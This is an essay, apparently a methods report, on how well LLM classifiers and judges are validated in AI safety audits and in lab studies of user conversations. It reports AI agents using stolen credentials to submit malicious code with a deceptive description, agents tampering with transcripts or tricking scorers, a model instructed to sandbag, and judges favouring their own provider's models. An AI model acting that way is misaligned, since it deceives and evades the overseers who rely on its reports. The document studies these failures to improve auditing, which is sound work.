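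The sensitivity figures may not apply to real sandbagging either. When METR searched its ordinary runs for sandbagging, it found only some agents that gave up early. It therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. If the auditors caught only 40% of real cases instead of 80%, a Rogan-Gladen correction based on the 80% would give an estimate less than half the true rate.

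METR also warns against treating the share of bad behaviour in MALT as a natural rate, because it deliberately searched for or produced such cases. Of the runs that people reviewed, 62% contained one of the labelled behaviours. A classifier's precision measured on that mix would greatly overstate its precision on ordinary traffic.

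## Testing the classifier on the material and languages it will meet

Suppose the auditor validated the classifier in March on English transcripts from a customer service agent. It caught 90% of deceptive transcripts and passed 95% of honest ones. By June, the provider has updated the underlying model, a colleague has added a sentence to the prompt, and the audited company has launched its agent in Hindi. Any of these changes could make both figures wrong.

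### What a validation result covers

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) define a judge as one model combined with one prompt. They started with 37 models and five types of prompt, and found that the best type of prompt depended heavily on the model. An auditor who moves a good prompt to another model therefore has a new classifier, which needs its own validation.

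The result also depends on the material, so several kinds of change should trigger new tests:

| What changed | What could go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's model version | Labels shift, or the model refuses some transcripts | Rerun the old validation set |
| The prompt | A fix for one kind of case breaks another | Rerun the old set, plus items that nobody used while editing |
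| The definition in the rubric | The old reference labels no longer apply | Have people relabel the set |
| The model being audited | Its style sets off more false alarms | Label a sample of its transcripts |
| The language, task or type of user | The classifier misses unfamiliar forms of the behaviour | Label a sample with people who know the language or task |
| The flag rate, for no known reason | Any of the above, or a real change in behaviour | Rerun the old set, then label a new sample |

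Rerunning the old set takes little work because it already has reference labels. The auditor should compare the two versions' labels item by item, since the new version could correct ten mistakes and make ten others without changing its accuracy. But the old set can't show how the classifier handles Hindi.

A new version may also refuse to label transcripts, as two models did for Hall and Thompson. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful. If the software records blocked transcripts as "not flagged", the audit will understate harm. Excluding them can have the same effect, so people should read at least a sample of the blocked transcripts.

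### Judges that did little better than guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges of harmful content handle distribution shift, meaning material that differs from what their developers validated them on. Four open-weight models responded to 100 harmful requests. The researchers sent some requests unaltered and used four kinds of attack on others to try to get around the models' refusals. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted responses rated 3 or higher as harmful.

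Four judges built for this task labelled a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Three kinds of shift affected it:

- **The model under test.** When requests were unaltered, one judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.
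- **The attack.** Another judge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC doesn't depend on where the cut-off for a flag lies, so moving the cut-off would not have helped much.
- **The subject.** Some requests produced responses that were much harder to judge. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests, although the researchers chose these by the judges' accuracy on the same data, so part of the gain is probably luck.

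These figures cover only the 6,642 responses that a fifth judge had already flagged, so they don't measure the judges' accuracy on all responses to attacks. The flagging removed most of the obvious refusals that the other four judges would have got right. The human labels also count an attempt to help as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may reflect a different definition of harm. The judges are older, specialised models, and newer ones might do better.

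The most worrying result may come from the screening itself. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, so the fifth judge's precision was 22%. (The paper reports that 78% were harmful, but its own counts give 22%.) Some attacks benefit from false alarms more than others. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any response. In one comparison it appeared to be the most effective attack, but it was the least effective after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

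As with comparisons between models, an auditor who compares attacks should therefore label a sample from each one.

### Criteria, subjects and languages

Canada's National Research Council ran a broader test for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Besides rating requests, the six models tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues judged GPT-4o-mini's responses on six yes/no criteria. The material included 300 responses to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions and 56 to requests involving violence and other overt harms. Krippendorff's alpha among the six judges in English was:

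| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

A single dissenting judge, rather than random labelling, could explain an alpha as low as −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If five judges always said "safe" and a sixth said "unsafe" four times in five, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time, close to the actual 74%, and alpha would be about −0.15. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what "safe" means, and a rubric rule on regulated advice might resolve it.

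The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. For overt harms, alpha on safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. The size of the decline is uncertain because raw agreement fell only from 92% to about 90% and there were just 56 responses. Individual judges also rated the same response differently across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

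Without human labels, Vishnubhotla and colleagues couldn't determine which judge, or which language, gave the better answer. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 people who spoke English and at least one Indic language labelled 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The judge, GPT-4o, had an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, which suggests that a judge can work reasonably well outside English. An auditor working in Telugu still needs the kappa for Telugu, because a judge can fail in one language and still have a good average.

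Getting enough raters in each language is difficult. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its judges in seven countries, with one native speaker per country. With so few raters, if a judge matched the Japanese rater less often than the Spanish one, the judge might be worse at Japanese, or the Japanese rater might be stricter. Government institutes have shared the work in joint tests. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), each institute had people check the judge in its own language. A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges and translated their prompts, since the language of the instructions might also affect the labels.

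### Repeating, rewording and reformatting

Repeatability is how often a classifier gives the same label when run again on the same transcript. To measure it, the auditor runs the classifier several times on the same items and counts how many labels change. Repeatable labels can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues, for example, found a judge that repeated its position bias on every run. But if labels often change, a single run is a poor basis for acting on an individual case.

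Prompt sensitivity is how much the labels change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. An auditor can write five equivalent prompts, run them all on the same transcripts and publish the range of flag rates. If the rates run from 3% to 9%, the published rate of 5.85% depends heavily on which wording the auditor chose.

Changes to the transcript need similar tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from RAND that generates these tests automatically. It can add blank lines or spaces, paraphrase a response, or make it longer or shorter, none of which should change the label. It can also rewrite a response so that the correct label flips, which catches judges whose labels are consistent only because they don't depend on the content. People can review the altered items before they go to the judge.

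The researchers' trial of the tool on four judges doesn't establish their conclusion that formatting changes caused more trouble than paraphrasing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges averaged 50% to 62% on the formatting tests and 72% on paraphrases. But on FORTRESS, a test about security risks, they averaged 73% to 83% on formatting and 58% on paraphrases. The researchers had sampled only ten original items from each benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick scored 38% on unchanged copies from HarmBench and 93% on one of the formatting tests, an improvement that extra spaces are unlikely to have caused.

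The scores also combine two problems, mislabeling and sensitivity to changes such as formatting, because a judge passes only by giving the expected label. A judge that gives the original and the reformatted version the same wrong label will fail the formatting test, even though formatting made no difference. An auditor who uses the tool should compare the judge's label for each altered transcript with its label for the original, and start with far more than ten items.

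The tool's tests on agent transcripts were more informative. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to introduce a violation and 16 to remove one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 26 of the 32 correctly, so an auditor comparing only their accuracy would not see that they made different kinds of errors. Claude missed five violations and wrongly flagged one clean transcript, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four clean transcripts.

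Some rewrites that seem neutral change the meaning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, and Gemini's safety labels matched across versions only 78% of the time. But one version was deliberately more enthusiastic and another more cautious. A confident investment tip may be less safe than a hesitant one, so a changed label isn't always a mistake.

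### Judges that score their own provider's models

A judge may favour models from its own provider. To test this, the auditor has judges from several providers score the same responses, then separates favouritism from general leniency.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A safe response would acknowledge that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models from four providers responded to each conversation, and the same four judged all 200 responses. The judges' agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters.

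GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own responses appropriate, while the other three judges averaged 70% for the same responses. Part of this 16-point gap reflects general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also rated 83% of other models' responses appropriate, compared with an average of 78% from the other providers' judges. Subtracting that 5-point difference leaves 11 points that could be favouritism.

When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, the second-lowest rate among the models, though a single response separated it from Grok 4.3. According to the other three judges, its rate was 30%, the second highest. Averaging all four judges gave the same ranking as averaging any three, so the problem came from letting a model grade itself alone.

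The evidence for favouritism is suggestive but limited. For GPT-5.5 alone, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with no effect. Across all four models, Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with every other possible pairing and got a p-value of 0.04, the lowest the test could give with only 24 pairings. The study also included only one model from each provider, so a judge might have been responding to a familiar writing style rather than to its provider's models as such. An auditor can avoid the problem by using a judge from a different provider, but still has to check that judge against human ratings.

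Afrasyab did this with 50 of the responses. Two independent clinicians, who didn't see the judges' labels, rated 52% and 70% of them appropriate, while the judges' rates ranged from 66% to 84%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. Afrasyab suggests they may have applied different but defensible policies, with one wanting the model to ask before advising and the other accepting conditional advice.

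### Why ten judges can be worth fewer than four

The argument for using a panel of judges to offset one judge's quirks goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem shows that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each is right more often than not and that they make their mistakes independently. LLM judges often don't make independent mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. They may all mistake a fluent, confident report for an honest one.

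*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. The earlier formula for several labels from one transcript shows that an average correlation of only 0.21 between judges' errors is enough to reduce ten judges to the equivalent of about 3.5. Even a thousand judges would then be equivalent to fewer than five. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different prompts did not remove the shared errors.

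Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence makes results look too certain. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a statistically significant result 79% of the time when it treated all votes as independent, but 52% of the time when it counted each pair once. An auditor with ten judges and 200 transcripts should calculate confidence intervals from 200 observations, not 2,000.

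The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to make the same mistakes. For some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. On the edited agent transcripts from Dev and colleagues, the best panel of three judges was no more accurate than the best single judge (both 91%).

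Agreement among the judges can still help an auditor decide which transcripts people should read first. In the medical study, all four judges rated 31 of the 50 responses appropriate, and the stricter clinician agreed on 74% of these. When two or three judges rated a response appropriate, that clinician agreed on only 2 of 10. But the clinician disagreed with about a quarter of those unanimous ratings, so people should also read some transcripts on which the judges agree.

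The panel's agreement with the clinicians also varied with the voting rule. Afrasyab compared the panel with the stricter clinician and found a kappa of 0.30 when two of four votes were enough to call a response appropriate, and 0.56 when all four had to agree. Grok alone reached 0.55. With only 50 responses, the confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't show that unanimity is the best rule, nor do they support assuming that a panel beats a good single judge.

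### METR's analysis agents

METR relied heavily on OpenAI models in its August 2026 investigation at OpenAI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often by directing other agents, and produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on another OpenAI model. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no instance of this.

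A second review did not always correct the analysis agents' tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

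One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR read selected passages and spot-checked the agents' work, but this was hard because the transcripts and analyses were difficult to follow.

METR also made several more systematic checks, including one of whether its transcripts were complete. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for their authors. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. An outside check improved on an earlier search of a smaller set of transcripts. METR had traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, and OpenAI traced 6 by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly.

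The transcripts lacked exact times for most actions, so METR estimated them from the known times. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them. One classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories.

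Most of these checks concern whether the record was complete and in the right order. METR's report gives no sensitivity or specificity for the twelve classifier sweeps, including the one behind its estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. Measuring them the usual way would have meant reading transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR could have roughly estimated sensitivity with much less reading by planting known cases in copies of some transcripts and counting how many the sweeps found.

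## What labs' validations establish in studies of user conversations

AI companies also use classifiers to study how people use their chatbots. Privacy rules keep raters from reading most of these conversations, so they validate the classifiers on other material. Three studies from Anthropic and one from OpenAI show which claims this kind of validation can support.

### The values Claude expresses

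*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied which values Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use. A classifier selected 308,210 of 700,000 randomly sampled conversations as calling for subjective judgment. Claude then listed the values the assistant showed in each one, producing 3,307 different values. It also sorted the assistant's reactions to the user's values into types, from strong support (28.2% of conversations) to strong resistance (3.0%).

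Six people checked the labels on 80 conversations. With so many possible values, a person would rarely write exactly the same list as the model. The raters therefore thought of values they would have listed, then checked whether the model's list covered them and whether its written reasoning made sense. They accepted Claude's values in 79 conversations (98.8%), users' values in 75 (93.8%) and the type of reaction in 72 (90.0%). The 95% interval for the acceptance rate of Claude's values is about 93% to 99.8%.

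The raters saw the model's answer, so they were verifying it rather than labelling blind. The 98.8% figure also has no baseline. A list such as "helpfulness, clarity, thoroughness" would suit almost any competent response, so raters might accept it even for the wrong conversation. Huang and colleagues could have tested this by mixing in lists from other conversations. If raters had accepted 60% of the swapped lists, the 98.8% would be much weaker evidence than if they had accepted 5%.

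Huang and colleagues used six raters but did not test how well they agreed with each other, which they describe as a limitation. The 80 conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback, which people may do mostly when an answer is unusually good or bad. In the main text of the conference version, Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that reviewers verified that the extracted values "accurately represent the conversations" 98.8% of the time. A safer claim is that raters found the list of values acceptable in 79 of 80 conversations.

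The check is even weaker evidence about rare labels. If the 80 conversations had the same mix as the full study, only two or three of them involved strong resistance, so the 90.0% figure barely supports the 3.0% estimate.

The study's figures also show how much a definition can matter. The classifier for reactions counted values that users stated explicitly or strongly implied, and found them in 64.3% of conversations. The classifier that listed users' values counted only explicitly stated ones, and found them in 45.1%.

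### Claude's own values or the user's order

The raters had trouble with text that Claude wrote on request. If a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the answer, so it counts as a value under the study's definition. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't show that Claude holds the value. They found it harder to separate values that guide a response from values Claude holds in real-world text, such as marketing copy, than in short stories.

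This problem also biased the labels for reactions. The classifier often chose "strong support" when a user had asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post, because the task was to express the user's values forcefully. The 28.2% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how often Claude endorses users' beliefs, and adding more conversations would not correct the bias.

Labels for users' values may have the same problem. The most common value was "authenticity", which appeared most often in tasks that involved writing marketing content, fiction and career materials. Someone who asks for an authentic-sounding advertisement may mainly value sales. It would help to label the values wanted in a requested text separately from the user's own, much as Rodrigues separated an agent's own errors from errors it attributed to a teammate.

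The study is more convincing about large differences between tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" appearing disproportionately in relationship advice. It also found rare values, such as "sexual exploitation" and "dominance", that pointed to possible jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Most of these values appeared in about 0.01% of conversations. The researchers passed the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams, who could investigate them without knowing exactly how common they were.

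### Conversations that could disempower users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. They call the first "reality distortion potential". A severe case would be Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales of this kind and on four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% received a severe rating for reality distortion potential.

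To validate Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 260 cases (74.3%) and was within one level in 337 (96.3%). Sharma and colleagues report only the within-one-level figure in their main text, as "over 95%".

That figure needs a baseline, because guessing at random among four levels often lands within one level of the right answer:

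| The person's rating | Ratings that count as within one level | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, mild | 50% |
| Mild | None, mild, moderate | 75% |
| Moderate | Mild, moderate, severe | 75% |
| Severe | Moderate, severe | 50% |

If the person used all four levels equally often, random guessing would score 62.5%. A classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only when the person's rating was severe, so it would score 75% if a quarter of the person's ratings were severe and 95% if a twentieth were. Sharma and colleagues don't publish how often the person chose each level. They included extra conversations that a classifier had predicted to be severe, but a conversation that is severe on one scale may be "none" on the other six.

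Only 13 of Opus's 350 ratings were two or more levels off, compared with 34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had slightly more exact matches. But mistakes of a single level also affect the published rates. If Opus rates a moderate conversation as severe, the rating counts as a success on the within-one measure but still adds a false case to the published 0.076%.

The exact-match figure is also less certain than 350 ratings would suggest. If Opus's mistakes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the ratings carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 82%. Since there was only one rater, the figure measures agreement with that person rather than accuracy.

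A second rater might well have disagreed with the first. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often created reality distortion potential by sycophantically validating what users already believed. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three authors agreed on criteria before labelling chatbot conversations for sycophancy, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.11. Kappa was low partly because most labels were "yes", but the three also disagreed about how much agreeableness was excessive. Raters have to make much the same judgment to tell mild reality distortion potential from moderate.

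### Rates below one in a thousand

Because Sharma and colleagues chose the 50 conversations partly by predicted severity, the 74.3% applies to an artificial mix of conversations.

Correcting for the sample's mix of labels can change the result a lot. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors blindly rated whether the assistant had completed the user's task in 300 conversations, 100 for each of the three labels an LLM had assigned. The LLM agreed with the first author on 52% of the conversations and with the second on 39%. Weighting the results to match the full dataset raised estimated agreement to 72% for the first author and 81% for the second, reversing their order. Sharma and colleagues don't report a weighted figure.

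Having two raters also exposed a problem with the construct in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. The raters, both authors, agreed with each other on only 62% of the labels (kappa 0.25). They concluded that, apart from simple errors, the LLM's labels mostly reflected whether the task was concrete enough to complete at all.

The 0.076% figure depends most on how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. A cheaper classifier first screened out most of the conversations, leaving 110,233 for Opus, which rated about 1,140 of them as severe for reality distortion potential. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5% of the conversations it received as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A validation set of 50 conversations can't detect an error rate that low. At a rate of 0.1%, about a tenth of the severe ratings would be false alarms, and ruling out a higher rate would take some 3,000 labels, as in the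 Pinterest example.

The study's privacy rules did not allow the much easier method of reading 100 of the 1,140 conversations and counting the false alarms.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening classifier screened out 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test measures agreement with Opus, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed.

The validation was weakest for the rarest and most serious outcomes. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found that users had acted on distorted beliefs or shown other signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and found regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018%. To validate these classifiers, they adjusted the prompts until the results matched their own judgments on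 "a handful" of positive examples. They found no positive examples for distorted value judgments.

They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during their search for examples. This is weak evidence. If the final prompt flagged five conversations and all five were real cases, precision could still be as low as 55%, and adjusting the prompt on those same five conversations would make precision look higher than it was. The published 95% interval for the first rate, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error.

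Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because many users who regret following advice never return to tell Claude. But false alarms would inflate the rates, and the validation can't show which effect is larger.

The paper also warns against treating its results as high-precision estimates. That warning should apply to its calculation that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

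Their comparison between topics is better supported. Opus rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. The difference would be false only if Opus wrongly flagged about 7% of relationship conversations but hardly any about software. That could happen, since people discussing relationships use more of the language that the rubric describes, but labelling a couple of hundred relationship conversations would detect it.

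### Support, advice and companionship

Anthropic had used a better design in an earlier study of emotional conversations, which drew on about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three raters first labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements. They then independently labelled 100 more, all from users who had opted in to sharing data. Human and Claude labels matched 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, such as counselling or companionship, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted Claude to write something.

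Anthropic had set a minimum of 80% for agreement between people and Claude. It also measured agreement between people in its pilot studies, but the appendix doesn't report the figure, so readers can't tell whether 84.3% is close to the best a rater could achieve. The 89.8% is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that always answered "no" could have scored as high if Claude seldom pushed back.

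To check whether its categories left anything out, Anthropic had Claude decide separately which of 116,015 conversations were emotionally significant. Of the significant ones, 86% fell into at least one of the study's six categories. Many of the others were about medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had intended to exclude. This is useful evidence of coverage, but Claude made both judgments and could have missed the same conversations twice.

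The study also found that people's messages usually became slightly more positive during coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations. Anthropic tested the classifier that measured this on two sets of film reviews, where it was 92.4% and 84.1% accurate, and on tweets, where it was 67.6% accurate. These tests don't show whether it can detect a change in how a distressed person feels.

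Anthropic prompted the classifier to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the expressed tone. The prompt's example of a positive message is "I feel such peace thinking about death", which could be a warning sign of suicide if someone in counselling said it. Anthropic says the classifier measures how people express themselves, so the result supports a claim about tone, but not the claim that people felt better after talking to Claude.

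### Mental health conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis and how much an update to GPT-5 improved ChatGPT's responses. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

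OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, and compares the task to screening for a rare disease. But it doesn't publish the sensitivity or precision of its classifiers, or say whether it corrected the rates for errors. The true rate equals the flag rate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. If 0.15% is an uncorrected flag rate, the true rate would be about 0.08% with a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 90%, but 0.27% with a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%.

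Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI presents this as a measure of how much professional opinion varies and calls the reliability "fair", but gives no kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians considered half of the responses desirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if they considered 80% desirable.

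These figures describe clinicians' agreement about ChatGPT's responses, so they don't validate the classifiers used to estimate how many users are in crisis.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. This table shows the reduction in undesired responses, with the middle column calculated from OpenAI's scores before and after the update:

| Subject | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the earlier GPT-5 | Estimate for real traffic, compared with the earlier GPT-5 |
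|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | About 80% |

Every measure shows an improvement, so the new model's responses probably got better. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the columns are based on different conversations and the clinicians compared the new model with an older one.

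The automated tests for mental health and emotional reliance may also exaggerate the gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different cases, would therefore score higher than the old one.

LLM judges graded these tests, and OpenAI used the same written guides both to train the model and to track its performance. If a judge wrongly scores certain reassuring phrases as good care, training could teach the model to use those phrases. OpenAI could check this by comparing the judges' labels with clinicians' ratings of the same responses, but the addendum includes no such comparison.

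### Raters who can't read the audited conversations

In all three Anthropic studies, raters validated the classifiers on conversations from outside the main sample. Anthropic's research tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), shows researchers only totals and descriptions of groups above a minimum size. This protects people who tell a chatbot about sensitive matters such as abuse or suicidal thoughts, but it means raters have to work with public datasets or conversations that users chose to share.

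The conversations used to validate a classifier can differ a lot from the audited ones. In the disempowerment study, the screening classifier kept 21.6% of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, but only 7.35% of ordinary traffic. Relevant conversations were apparently about three times as common in the feedback set, so the classifier's error rates may differ between the two sets.

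Researchers who can read the conversations can do much more to validate a classifier. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), three raters labelled each of 560 messages without seeing the LLM's labels. The raters' Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, and the LLM's kappa with their majority label was 0.57.

Two of the researchers then read every message the LLM had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and published just the confirmed counts. Without this check, the count of messages with violent thoughts would have been 62% too high. The check couldn't find messages the LLM had missed, because it covered only flagged messages.

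In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study its usage data for the first time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each chose questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish results that Anthropic didn't like, but they couldn't read the conversations, and nobody could check Claude's answers against the original text.

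The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and check Claude's answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch.

Anthropic also warns that the accuracy figures in its 2024 paper on Clio cover only the topics of conversations. They don't apply when Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, which is what the Oxford group is studying. In the group's early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude labelled both the warmth and the positivity after reading the same conversation, so part of this link may come from how Claude interprets a friendly exchange.

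METR used Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI. It checked these estimates without reading the audited conversations, by comparing Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which helps with comparisons between models but doesn't show whether the estimates are too high overall. Estimates that were always twice the true time would correlate perfectly with it and still double the apparent speedup from using AI.

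Other researchers sometimes rely on published validations when they reuse a company's classifiers. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) took its prompts and categories from earlier large-scale research on ChatGPT and did not validate them again, on the grounds that the earlier researchers had already done so. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, did check its classifiers again. One author labelled 194 conversations blind. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use had a kappa of 0.82, but another classifier seemed to overuse the label "expressing", so the paper treats its rate for that label as an upper bound.

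A company could do a similar check on its own traffic by asking a random sample of users to let raters read one of their conversations. Users who agree might differ from those who refuse, but the company could compare the classifier's flag rates for the two groups without anyone reading the conversations of those who refused. In a study of disempowerment, it could also ask the users who agreed whether they regretted following Claude's advice, which an outside rater can only guess.

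## What labs' validations establish for judges in alignment tests

In the studies of Claude's users, privacy rules prevented raters from reading most of the conversations. Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, usually have a second model play the user, so researchers can read every transcript and a human check of the judge should be easier to run and publish. Yet Anthropic's announcements of Petri, the tool it has used to test every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, contain less evidence about the judge than its studies of real conversations did.

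### How Petri works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a free tool. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario such as a user in a manic episode who wants praise. An auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's background instructions and talks to the target. It also makes up the results of any software tools the target calls. If the target pushes back, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Finally, a judge reads the transcript and scores it.

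The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, allows conversations of up to 30 turns by default. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and writes a justification that cites specific messages. A person can quickly check a high score by reading those messages, but has to read the whole transcript to find something the judge overlooked.

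The scores matter beyond Anthropic's own research. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic also uses Petri in the alignment assessments it publishes in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment in one of several arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

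### Which judges people have checked

The first Petri announcement covers 14 models and 111 seeds but doesn't compare the judge's scores with human labels on any dimension. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) and Meridian Labs' introduction to the current version don't either. The first announcement leaves the details of the method to a longer technical report, so someone may have checked the judge. But a reader who sees only the published charts can't tell which dimensions the judge scores well.

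Other tools come with a human check. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an Anthropic tool that measures how often, and how severely, a model shows one chosen behaviour. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has a model grade chatbots' answers in 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. The table also includes the automated tests of sensitive conversations that OpenAI described in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card:

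| Judge | Human raters | Items they labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, all versions | None reported in the announcements or the current introduction | – | – |
| Bloom | The researchers | 40 transcripts | Spearman correlation of 0.86 for the best of 11 judges |
| HealthBench | Physicians | More than 60,000 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion | Macro F1 of 0.71 |
| OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations | None reported in the addendum | – | – |

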